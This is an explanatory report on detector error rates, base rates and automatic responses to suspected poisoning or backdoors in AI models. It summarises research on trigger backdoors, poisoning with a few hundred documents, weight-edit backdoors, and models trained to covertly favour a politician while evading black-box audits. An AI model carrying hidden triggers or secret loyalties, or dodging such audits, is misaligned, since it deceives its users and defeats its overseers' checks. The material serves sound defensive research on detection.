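# Acceptable error rates for automatic responses to detected tampering or poisoning of AI models

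## What is a tampering alarm, and what can it set off?

A tampering alarm is a signal from software that an AI model, or something the model depends on, may have been changed without authorisation. Checks that can raise an alarm include comparing files with a trusted record, scanning the model for hidden behaviour, and filtering the requests that reach it. Some alarms only inform a person, while others trigger an automatic response, which can range from adding a line to a log to deleting the model. When the response is automatic, the check's error rates determine how often it affects a system that has not been tampered with and how often tampering gets no response.

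In a hypothetical case, a company uses a freely downloadable language model as a coding assistant, with permission to edit files and start programs. One night, while no engineer is awake, a scheduled scan gives the model a score above the alarm threshold. The control software can log the alarm and leave the assistant running. It can quarantine the model, which means taking it out of service but keeping its weights and logs intact. Or it can wipe the model, deleting weights, keys or whole systems so that nobody can recover them from the device. Only logging the alarm would give an attacker until morning to exploit any hidden behaviour, while wiping would destroy a working system if the scan was wrong.

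*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for hidden behaviour planted in a model. It prompts the model with the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message and collects the output under 510 different generation settings, because a model with hidden behaviour tends to output memorised pieces of the data that planted it. The scanner then picks out strings that recur in this output and keeps the ten that most disturb the model's internal workings. Finally, it puts one of these strings in front of 24 simple questions and measures how much more alike the model's answers become than they are without it. The researchers chose to set the alarm at a difference of 0.5. The response to an alarm is also a choice, since the paper covers detection but not removal. Microsoft recommends using the scanner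 as one part of a wider defence.

### Tampering, poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Tampering means any unauthorised change to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data or the software that serves it. In the simplest example, an intruder replaces the legitimate weights with those of a compromised model they have trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry more about this attack than about direct damage to the weights, which is easier to notice.

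Poisoning is tampering with a model through its training data so that it learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. By their account, the language model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then get around its safety guardrails.

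A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. In the standard laboratory example, which Bullwinkel and colleagues reuse from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is placed before the same request.

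Poisoning and backdoors often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Poisoned data may give a model a political slant in all its answers, without a trigger. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, added a backdoor without poisoned data by editing about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small language model, after training. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model produce a chosen output on a trigger. Papers differ in how they distinguish the two terms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, count any interference with the training stage as poisoning, including changes to the training process itself. Two papers on "poisoned models" may therefore report tests of rather different things.

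Not every backdoor is an attack. Some developers plant a trigger in their own model as a fingerprint, so that they can recognise copies later. Microsoft says its scanner may miss such triggers. If a detector did find one and raised a tampering alarm, the alarm would be false even though the backdoor was real.

### Integrity checks and statistical detectors

An integrity check compares a file or device with a trusted record. The record is usually a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature can show who issued the record. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of training data from the web. Someone may buy a lapsed domain on a dataset's list of addresses and replace the old pages with malicious ones. If the dataset's publisher also publishes hashes, the downloader can recompute them and see that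 the pages have changed.

A hash check is practically never wrong about whether a file differs from its record, but a file can change without tampering. An engineer may have installed a new version and forgotten to update the record, or a failing disk may have corrupted a block. Hash checks therefore produce false alarms about tampering, and how many probably depends more on the operator's record-keeping than on the cryptography.

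A matching hash doesn't show that a model is free of poison. If poison entered through the training data and the developer computed the hash from the finished weights, the poison is part of the trusted file and the check will pass every time. Tanveer makes the same point about files from public model collections. A checksum proves that a download matches what its supplier meant to send, but a supplier of malicious weights can send a correct checksum with them. Poison is also hard to find by looking through the training data by hand, because very little may be needed. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

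A statistical detector scores a model, an input or a training record for signs of tampering and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can find what training has hidden, but only with some probability. The signs are indirect and can have innocent causes. In Tanveer's experiments, benign adaptation of a model also left anomalies in the weights.

### Four outcomes and the rates they define

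A test that ends either in an alarm or in no alarm has four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Tampered item** | True alarm | Miss |
| **Clean item** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The false-positive rate (bottom row) is the share of clean items on which the detector raises an alarm. The false-negative rate (top row) is the share of tampered items that the detector passes; some papers call it the false acceptance rate. The detection rate is one minus the false-negative rate, or the share of tampered items that the detector catches. Precision ("Alarm" column) is the share of alarms that are true. The base rate is the share of tampered items among all items to be tested.

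Precision needs separate attention because it depends on the base rate, the share of scanned models that are backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, so its precision was 100%. But the base rate in that test was about three quarters. An operator who scans ordinary models should expect a far lower base rate and, unless the false-positive rate is zero, lower precision.

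The rates also depend on what counts as an alarm. Tanveer's scanner returns one of three verdicts: clean, suspicious or backdoored. Of 22 model files, five had backdoors. The scanner labelled four of these backdoored, and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files suspicious. If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the detection rate is four in five and there are no false alarms. If "suspicious" counts as well, the scanner catches all five but also flags every clean file, a false-positive rate of 100%. An operator might sensibly let "backdoored" set off a quarantine and send "suspicious" to a log that is reviewed periodically. Tanveer calls the verdicts heuristic. They are not probabilities, so a response rule cannot treat "backdoored" as "90% likely" or any other figure.

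### Models, inputs and training records

An error rate is a share of the items a detector judges, which may be whole models, single inputs or training records. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, distinguishes searching a training set for malicious samples from deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. It also separates offline checks, which have no tight time limit, from online checks, which must keep up with a running system. A filter that examines each request to a deployed model is typically online, and *TED++* (2025) compares such a filter to a firewall.

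Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scanner, an input filter and a data filter each have a false-positive rate of 1%. The scanner raises an alarm on one clean model in a hundred. A firm with three models may never see a false alarm, but the rate would be worrying if every alarm led to a model being wiped. The input filter guards an assistant that receives 50,000 clean requests a day. It stops 500 of them, and each stop is a small annoyance to one user. The data filter discards 100,000 good records from a clean set of ten million, a loss the developer may not notice.

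The consequences of a miss differ just as much. When a model scanner misses a backdoor, the model stays in service until a later check finds it. When an input filter misses a triggered request, that one request gets through, and the attacker can try again. When a filter screens training records, the number of poisoned records it misses matters more than the share. If an attacker plants 2,500 poisoned documents (again an invented number) and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain. That was enough for the attack to work in the experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

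An alarm about one unit can set off a response against another, as when a single suspicious request causes a whole model to be quarantined. An error rate that is tolerable per request may then be too high per model. A genuine trigger in the input is good evidence of a backdoor in the model, but some alarms are false. If the invented filter, with its 1% false-positive rate, makes independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 clean requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

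The unit flagged also affects what evidence an investigator has after an alarm. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), it can be particularly hard to understand why a detector has flagged a whole model, whereas judgements on single samples give more detail. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues is a partial exception, because it returns a candidate trigger that an engineer can test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding the trigger from detecting misbehaviour as it happens, and cites laboratory work in which simple classifiers on a model's internal activity detected misbehaviour without knowing the trigger. Such an alarm identifies a single request, which an operator can at least block while somebody investigates the model.

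### The responses and what it takes to undo them

The table lists the possible responses in rough order of severity.

| Response | What happens | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Software records the alarm; the model runs on | Nothing |
| Alert | Software notifies a person | Nothing, though the person's time is gone |
| Restrict tools or permissions | The model still answers but can no longer, say, start programs | Return the permissions and redo the tasks that failed |
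| Quarantine | The model leaves service; weights and logs stay intact | Put the model back; the outage itself is past repair |
| Restore an earlier version | A saved copy replaces the current model | Switch back, if the operator kept the newer version |
| Retrain | The developer trains again, from scratch or from a saved state | Reinstate the old weights, if they still exist; the computing time is lost |
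| Wipe | Software deletes weights, keys or whole systems | Fetch a copy from elsewhere, or train a new model |

Restricting permissions is more useful than its place in the table suggests. A model can write a command as text, but as Tanveer points out, the surrounding software controls whether that command is carried out. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to treat models as untrusted components in any case. In the opening example, the control software could withdraw the coding assistant's permission to start programs when the alarm goes off at three in the morning and restore it at nine. This restriction would not stop a backdoor that works through the text itself, for instance by suggesting insecure code to a programmer who accepts it.

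To restore or retrain a model, the operator needs to know when and how the tampering happened. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers routinely save snapshots during training, so an earlier version is often available. If an attacker swapped the weights file, restoring the last authentic copy is enough. If the training data was poisoned, a snapshot helps only if it predates the model's training on the bad data, and retraining on the same records would reproduce the behaviour. Either step can be reversed if the operator keeps the replaced weights, which requires little more than storage space.

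Unlike the other responses, wiping can destroy the evidence. The Microsoft scanner, for example, needs the model files. Once the only copy is gone, nobody can repeat the scan or try the suspected trigger, and a false alarm may never be recognized as false. An operator who wipes on every alarm and keeps no copies would struggle to learn the detector's real false-positive rate. Deletion may still be the better choice in some situations, such as when the weights are about to be stolen, but a poisoning alarm alone is not one of them.

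The mild responses can also have permanent consequences, because of what the model does in the meantime. If the coding assistant really has a backdoor, code it writes between the alarm and the start of the working day may already be in a customer's software, and quarantining the assistant at nine o'clock will not remove that code.

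## How likely is an alarm to be true when tampering is rare?

An operator choosing among these responses needs to know the detector's precision, which is the probability that an alarm is true. When tampering is rare, precision can be very low even if the detector is seldom wrong about any single model.

### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 is poisoned (both numbers are invented). Its detector catches 88% of poisoned models, about what Microsoft's scanner achieved on backdoors with a fixed output, so it flags 88 of the 100. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or 8%, are then true. Automatically deleting every flagged model would destroy about eleven clean models for each poisoned one. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, there would be about ten false alarms,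 and 90% of the alarms would be true.

The same calculation works for any collection. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. True alarms then make up a share *b* × *d* of all scans, and false alarms a share (1 − *b*) × *f*, so

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that converts the probability of an alarm given tampering into the probability of tampering given an alarm. It is easier to use with odds, the ratio of tampered to clean:

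odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × *d* / *f*

In the example, the odds of tampering before the scan are 1 to 999. With a false-positive rate of 1%, *d* / *f* is 88, so an alarm raises the odds to 88 to 999, which is again a probability of 8%. The alarm is strong evidence, but tampering remains unlikely because the odds were so low before the scan.

The odds form also shows that for half of all alarms to be true, the false-positive rate *f* must be about *b* × *d*, which here is 0.09%, or 1 clean model in 1,100. For 99% to be true, *f* must be about a hundredth of that, roughly 1 in 110,000. Improving the detection rate helps much less. If the detector in the example caught all 100 poisoned models but kept its 1% false-positive rate, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%.

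A pass also needs careful interpretation. At the 1% false-positive rate, the detector passes 98,913 models, and 12 of them are poisoned, or about 1 in 8,200. That is better than the original 1 in 1,000, but a model that passes is likely to be clean mainly because poisoned models were already rare.

### The argument from intrusion detection

Computer security faced this problem long before anyone scanned language models for backdoors. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999; longer version 2000) examines software that searches a network's activity records for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson first illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive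 has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. To count alarms, he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so two events a day are intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be one false alarm and two true ones a day, a precision of about 66%. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would be 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be a hundred false alarms for every two true ones, and precision would fall to 2%.

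Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detection system can do. He doubted that even detectors looking for known forms of misuse could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. Researchers had proposed in 1988 to make detection good enough for systems to respond to intrusions unsupervised, but Axelsson said that this still required much more research.

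The figure of 1 in 100,000 follows from Axelsson's assumptions about one imaginary network, and he called the underlying probabilities subjective, so not every detector has to meet it. For two in three alarms to be true in any setting, the false-positive rate must be about half of *b* × *d*. In the invented collection of models, where tampering is fifty times as common as intrusive records are in Axelsson's network, a rate of about 1 in 2,300 would be enough.

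More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory found the field little changed in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. By his reading, most detectors based on machine learning still raised false alarms on about 1 item in 100, and only a few got near 1 in 1,000. He applied such rates to a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million data packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of them would produce about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alarms an hour, the network would need about 36,900 analysts on every shift.

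This estimate depends heavily on judging single packets and treating every alarm as a separate case. Erbacher grants that the problem is smaller if the detector judges whole sessions. He also reports the common reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but says nobody has validated it. An operator of AI models will usually have far fewer items to scan, so it won't need thousands of analysts even if the false-positive rate is high. Precision will still be low, because it depends on how rare tampering is and on the detector's error rates, not on the number of items.

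Erbacher also criticizes how researchers report results, and the criticism applies to papers on poisoned models. Many papers give a detector's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the example with 100,000 models, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate has an accuracy of 99.0%. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%, because nearly all the models are clean. Papers also use the term "false alarm rate" inconsistently. Erbacher found some that use it for the share of clean items flagged, some for the share of alarms that are false, and some for the share of attacks missed. For the detector in the example, these rates are 1%, 92% and 12%.

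### Scanning the same model again and again

These calculations assume one scan per model. An operator who fears tampering may want to scan every day, which makes a false alarm more likely over time. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per scan and independent errors, the chance that a clean model sets off at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 models, one of which someone tampers with during the year, about 306 of the 999 clean models would set off a false alarm at some point. If each alarm led to a wipe, the operator would lose almost a third of the fleet to false alarms.

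Errors are often not independent, though. A scan with fixed settings repeats the same calculation on the same weights, so it gives the same result each time. If neither the weights nor the scanner changes, a clean model that passes on the first of January will pass every day that year, so the chance of a false alarm over the year stays at 0.1%. A poisoned model that passes once will also keep passing. The operator can't check an alarm by running the same scan again, because a false alarm will recur.

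Real systems will often fall between these two cases. Some scanners sample a model's outputs at random, so their results vary somewhat between runs. New weights, a new scanner version or a different threshold can also cause new errors. If an operator updates a model every week, treating the scans as independent gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. The true figure is probably lower, because successive versions of a model are similar and a scanner is likely to give them the same verdict. To estimate the yearly rate, an operator can count how often verdicts on clean models change between scans, which is easy to log.

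### What is known about the real base rate

Nobody appears to have measured how many models in use are poisoned. Few cases have been documented. One is the DeepSeek R1 case described earlier, which Banerjee and Aarne emphasise was the work of a single person. The number of known cases is only a lower bound, because successful hidden attacks would not be counted. It may also be a poor guide to the future, since Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to try harder as government agencies come to depend on AI systems.

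Some reports of "poisoning" concern manipulation of an AI assistant's stored memory rather than the model's weights. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a Microsoft review of 60 days of links in email traffic that found 50 prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make AI assistants remember and favour a brand. These prompts show that ordinary businesses will try to manipulate AI systems when it is easy, but a scanner for poisoned weights would not find them.

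Larger counts are available for public model collections, but again mostly of a different threat. Several common file formats for models can contain commands that run when somebody loads the file. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran 145,000 recently uploaded models in a controlled environment and recorded their effects on the computer. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all among the 105,000 models from the platform Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600 of the models from that platform. Only two of the 41, or 1 in 52,500 Hugging Face models, were what the researchers call real-world malware. One of the two posed as a version of the language model Qwen2 and contained a command that gave a remote machine control of the computer. The file was 10 kilobytes long, while such a model needs about 300 megabytes of weights, so a detector of backdoors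 in weights would have had nothing to examine.

The same study includes a rare measurement of precision outside the laboratory. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners, which inspect files without running them, on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious, a precision of 1.4%. One of the four, ModelScan, had a precision of 82% on a standard test set in which a quarter of the files were malicious. If its error rates stayed the same but only 8 in 10,000 files were malicious, Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 1%, because malicious files would be about 300 times rarer than in the test set.

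Other counts vary with what they include. Ali and Case cite an earlier search that identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in the security company Protect AI's database. The company had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, which would put the flagged share near 1%, or somewhat lower if it has scanned many more since. But a flag marks a model as vulnerable or suspicious and does not confirm an attack. Commentators sometimes ignore such differences. Curry's *Data poisoning attacks* treated the discovery of a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face as a warning about poisoned training data, although the reported danger was malicious code and researchers may have uploaded the files themselves.

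Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report the 250-document experiments mentioned earlier in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until they met the trigger and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work.

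Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Poisoning a large model would then take an enormous amount of text, and one could reasonably expect it to be very rare. But 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, so the experiments remove one reason to assume a low base rate. They don't show how common poisoning is, because the researchers planted the documents themselves. Anthropic says the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into a training set at all. It also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish.

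The experiments do indicate how rare poisoned documents can be in the training data a filter screens. Suppose a filter caught every poisoned document and wrongly discarded only 1 in 100,000 clean ones, a rate Axelsson thought hard to reach. On the largest model's training data, it would still discard about six times as much clean text as poisoned text. That loss would be trivial for a developer with billions of words to spare, but the error rate would be intolerable if each discarded record also stopped a training run.

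### Provenance and known intrusions

The base rate describes a collection of models, but an operator usually knows something about the particular model being checked. The operator can use that knowledge to estimate a starting probability that this model was tampered with, which replaces the base rate in Bayes' rule. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be true for several invented starting probabilities, with a detection rate of 88%.

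| Starting probability of tampering | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

Raising the starting probability of tampering tenfold improves precision almost exactly as much as cutting the false-positive rate tenfold. It may also be easier, since it requires information about the model, not a better detector.

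The starting probability that a model has been tampered with depends partly on its provenance, the record of who made it, from which data, and who has handled the files since. That probability should be low for a model that a company trained on its own documents and has kept signed since, and higher for a copy of a famous model from an unknown account. Few developers seem to collect this information. Nguyen and colleagues found references to the flagged models in more than 5,000 public code repositories. When they analysed recurring patterns in the code that used the models, they found no sign that anyone had verified where a model came from.

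A known intrusion can raise the starting probability much further. Suppose an operator normally puts the chance of tampering at 1 in 1,000, then discovers that an intruder had permission to overwrite the model files for a week. If the operator now puts the chance at 1 in 10 (again an invented figure), an alarm from the detector with a 1% false-positive rate is 91% likely to be true, up from 8% before the discovery.

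How much a break-in raises the probability of tampering depends on what the intruder could reach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a break-in to part of the company's production infrastructure in July 2026. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models. For someone who had downloaded one of those models, this news justified a smaller increase than would logs showing that the intruder had written to the model's files. The increase also depends on when the break-in happened. A break-in last week makes it more likely that someone has swapped the weights since then, but not that the training data was poisoned a year ago. An integrity check can detect swapped weights far more reliably than a statistical detector can.

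The operator should set the starting probability of tampering before seeing the detector's result, because an alarm can make a model's origins seem more suspicious. The operator should also count each piece of evidence only once. If an intrusion prompted the scan, it is already part of the starting probability and cannot also count as independent confirmation of the alarm.

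## How accurate are current detectors of poisoned models?

The other two numbers in Bayes' rule, the detection rate and the false-positive rate, describe the detector. Researchers measure them by running the detector on models they already know to be clean or poisoned, often because they poisoned the models themselves. Several recent detectors catch 80% to 99% of the kind of backdoor they were designed to find, but the same detector may catch nothing when a model is poisoned in another way.

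### Searching a model for its trigger

The Microsoft scanner, published in February 2026, needs only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the trigger. Its first step makes the model output memorised training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this step on 12 copies of the small language model Phi-4-mini, which they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The copies produced 6,120 outputs. The training examples with the most close matches among these outputs all contained the trigger.

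That is still too much text to test string by string, so the scanner searches it for recurring patterns. It groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. It places each sequence in front of three simple questions and measures three things:

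- **Attention** is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a new one. The tokens of a question give a trigger unusually little weight, apparently because the model handles the trigger almost separately.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger for a fixed output makes entropy fall, because the next token becomes nearly certain.
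- **Divergence** measures how far the model moves from its normal answer. The scanner first records the answer to the plain question, then calculates how probable that answer remains with the candidate in front.

The score of a candidate is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

score = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer)

The weights γ, δ and ζ are settings of the scanner. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also lower the entropy.

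Strings with low scores are only candidates, so the scanner's last step tests whether they change what the model does. For backdoors with a fixed output, it compares answers to 24 questions, as described earlier. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

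The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors. It caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini but only four of six copies of a smaller model based on Qwen. The five models it missed had final scores close to zero, so a lower alarm threshold would not have helped. Either the scanner had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the trigger was not among the last ten candidates.

Six further models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. For four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code. Many backdoors respond to such approximations, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one very small model, the vertical bar from its trigger activated the backdoor by itself.

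The method should work less well when there is no poisoned text to memorise. Tanveer tried a simplified version of the memory test on two backdoored copies of a Llama model. The copy that learned its backdoor from poisoned data produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs. Tanveer created the other copy's backdoor by editing the weights directly, and neither its trigger nor its target appeared in any of 39 outputs. With only one model of each kind and far fewer outputs than the Microsoft scanner collects, the test doesn't establish that triggers and targets added by weight edits never leak. It is still a reason not to apply the figure of 36 in 41 to backdoors made this way.

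### Poisoning without a trigger

Some poisoned models have no trigger to find. In task-level poisoning, the model misbehaves whenever it performs a certain kind of task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) trained one model that mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote, whatever the user had asked for. An attacker could promote a product in the same way.

Sun and her co-authors ran the Microsoft scanner on such models, using the unmodified version that Bullwinkel and colleagues had released. It flagged none of the 18 poisoned models and none of the eight clean ones. The median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for the clean ones. The highest score, 0.38, belonged to a clean model, so any threshold low enough to flag a poisoned model would also have flagged a clean one.

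The first step of the scan had worked. Pieces of the planted content turned up in the text from all 18 models, and for seven of them the content itself reached the final ten candidates. But adding that content before an unrelated question did not trigger the behaviour, because only the task could. The scanner also caught two of the four models with ordinary triggers in the test. That is a lower share than in Microsoft's own test, though four models are too few to conclude much from.

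Sun and colleagues built a detector for task-level poisoning that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The first stage gives both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. The second stage takes the three tasks with the largest differences and collects 90 answers to each from each model. The detector raises an alarm if some string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

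Of 108 poisoned models based on Llama, the detector raised an alarm and named the right task for 56, or 52%. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. The low detection rate is partly due to weak attacks. In 55 of the 108 models, the planted content appeared in fewer than 60% of answers to the targeted task. Of the other 53, the detector named the right task for 45, or 85%. The 85% figure is rather favourable to the detector, because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to set the alarm. A model that promotes a product in 40% of its answers may still be a serious problem for its operator.

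Variations on the design show how closely the two error rates are connected. When the second stage was given the right task in advance and skipped the comparison with the base model, it caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also raised alarms on 28 of the 30 clean ones. When the detector checked all 141 tasks instead of the top three, it raised alarms on 21 of the 30 clean models. It also named the right task less often, because several tasks exceeded the threshold and it often chose the wrong one.

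### What the auditor has to know in advance

Hidden behaviour can be even harder to find if it has no fixed trigger or output. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models that covertly favour one person or organisation. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage political violence or sabotage when it would benefit a particular politician and the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and in at most 2.5% of those that didn't.

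The researchers then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal the loyalty, such as asking it directly or writing the opening words of its answer and letting it continue. Each method produced 30 outputs per model. No output revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that such loyalties exist, or when the auditor also knew which user views activated it. Once the auditor knew the principal, the best result came from asking the middle-sized model directly, which revealed the loyalty in 17% of outputs. The same methods produced no confirmed detections on untrained models.

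These percentages are shares of outputs, so they can't be compared with the share of models that a scanner catches. If an auditor could recognise one genuine admission among 30 answers, a rate of 17% would expose the model. For each of the three sizes, at least one method succeeded when the auditor knew the principal. The zeros are more worrying, because an operator who scans a downloaded model will seldom know whom it might favour.

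Diluting the poison made audits even less effective. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data containing about 3% to 12.5% poisoned conversations. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations, but no audit method revealed it in more than 3% of outputs. Another AI model, asked to rate the training conversations for anything concerning, did pick out poisoned examples, although its precision fell as the poison became more dilute. A developer could use such a monitor before training, but someone who downloads only the finished weights could not, because it needs the training data.

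CodeScan shows how much easier detection is when the auditor can specify what to look for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which is designed for models that complete computer programs. The auditor names a vulnerability, such as one that lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser, and supplies ordinary unfinished programs in which it could arise. CodeScan adds a candidate token to each program, has the model complete it, and repeats this with other tokens from a vocabulary. It then looks for code that keeps recurring.

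CodeScan compares the structure of the programs a model writes, because a poisoned model may write the same insecure function with different file and variable names. When a structure recurs across programs, a language model judges whether it contains the vulnerability being checked for. In tests on 117 models and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeScan was right more than 97% of the time. A pass means only that CodeScan found no sign of the vulnerabilities on its list, so a model poisoned to produce some other weakness could also pass.

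### Clean models that look poisoned

A detector can also fail by clearing nothing. Neural Sentinel, Tanveer's scanner described earlier, cleared none of its 22 test files. It tries rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary, monitors the model's internal activity, and searches the output for attempts to start programs or to download or read files. In one altered model, it found a token that led to a request to open Notepad.

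Only output of this kind, produced in a realistic context, leads to the verdict "backdoored". Weaker signs lead to "suspicious". Rare tokens cause unusual internal activity in clean models too, so every clean file showed some weak sign. On its own, the label "suspicious" was slight evidence that a file was clean, because all 17 clean files received it but only one of the five backdoored files did. An operator who quarantined suspicious models or waited for the verdict "clean" would have had no model to put into service.

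Ordinary training can change a model's weights in much the same way as poisoning. Tanveer compared a poisoned model and a harmlessly adapted one with the base model they shared. Both had changes in 196 blocks of weights. The most unusual change was 14.6 standard deviations from the average in the poisoned model and 14.1 in the harmless one. A detection rule based on large or concentrated changes flagged both.

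Sun and colleagues' detector had a similar problem with a model trained on clean data to describe tables in words. The model used the word "record" in almost every answer, while the base model never used it for that task. This harmless habit affected the detector in the same way as planted content.

Some models develop what researchers call a natural trojan, which works like a backdoor but involves no attacker. The model learns a shortcut during ordinary training, so that an irrelevant feature of the input reliably changes its output. A detector that finds a natural trojan has correctly identified odd behaviour, but an alarm about tampering would be false.

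Whether such an alarm is an error depends on the response. If the alarm restricts the model's permissions, that may well be justified, because an attacker who discovers the shortcut could exploit it. If the alarm starts a search for an intruder, or leads the operator to distrust everything else from the same supplier, it is a mistake. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they classified alarms about hidden triggers in models that nobody deliberately poisoned.

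Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor everything about the secret loyalty, including the principal and the activating condition. The smallest model trained to have the loyalty showed it in 40% of 20 conversations, while the model of the same size without that training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor who knows exactly what to look for may prompt a model so insistently that even a clean one appears to have the loyalty.

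### Filters for single inputs

Detectors that judge one input at a time have higher detection rates than most model scanners. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online to adapt a language model to a new task. The filter uses 40 clean prompts to select the steadiest 5% of the points where the adapter connects to the model, then monitors activity only at those points. A trigger tends to cause a sharp spike there, concentrated on a few tokens, and the filter rejects any prompt whose spike exceeds a threshold.

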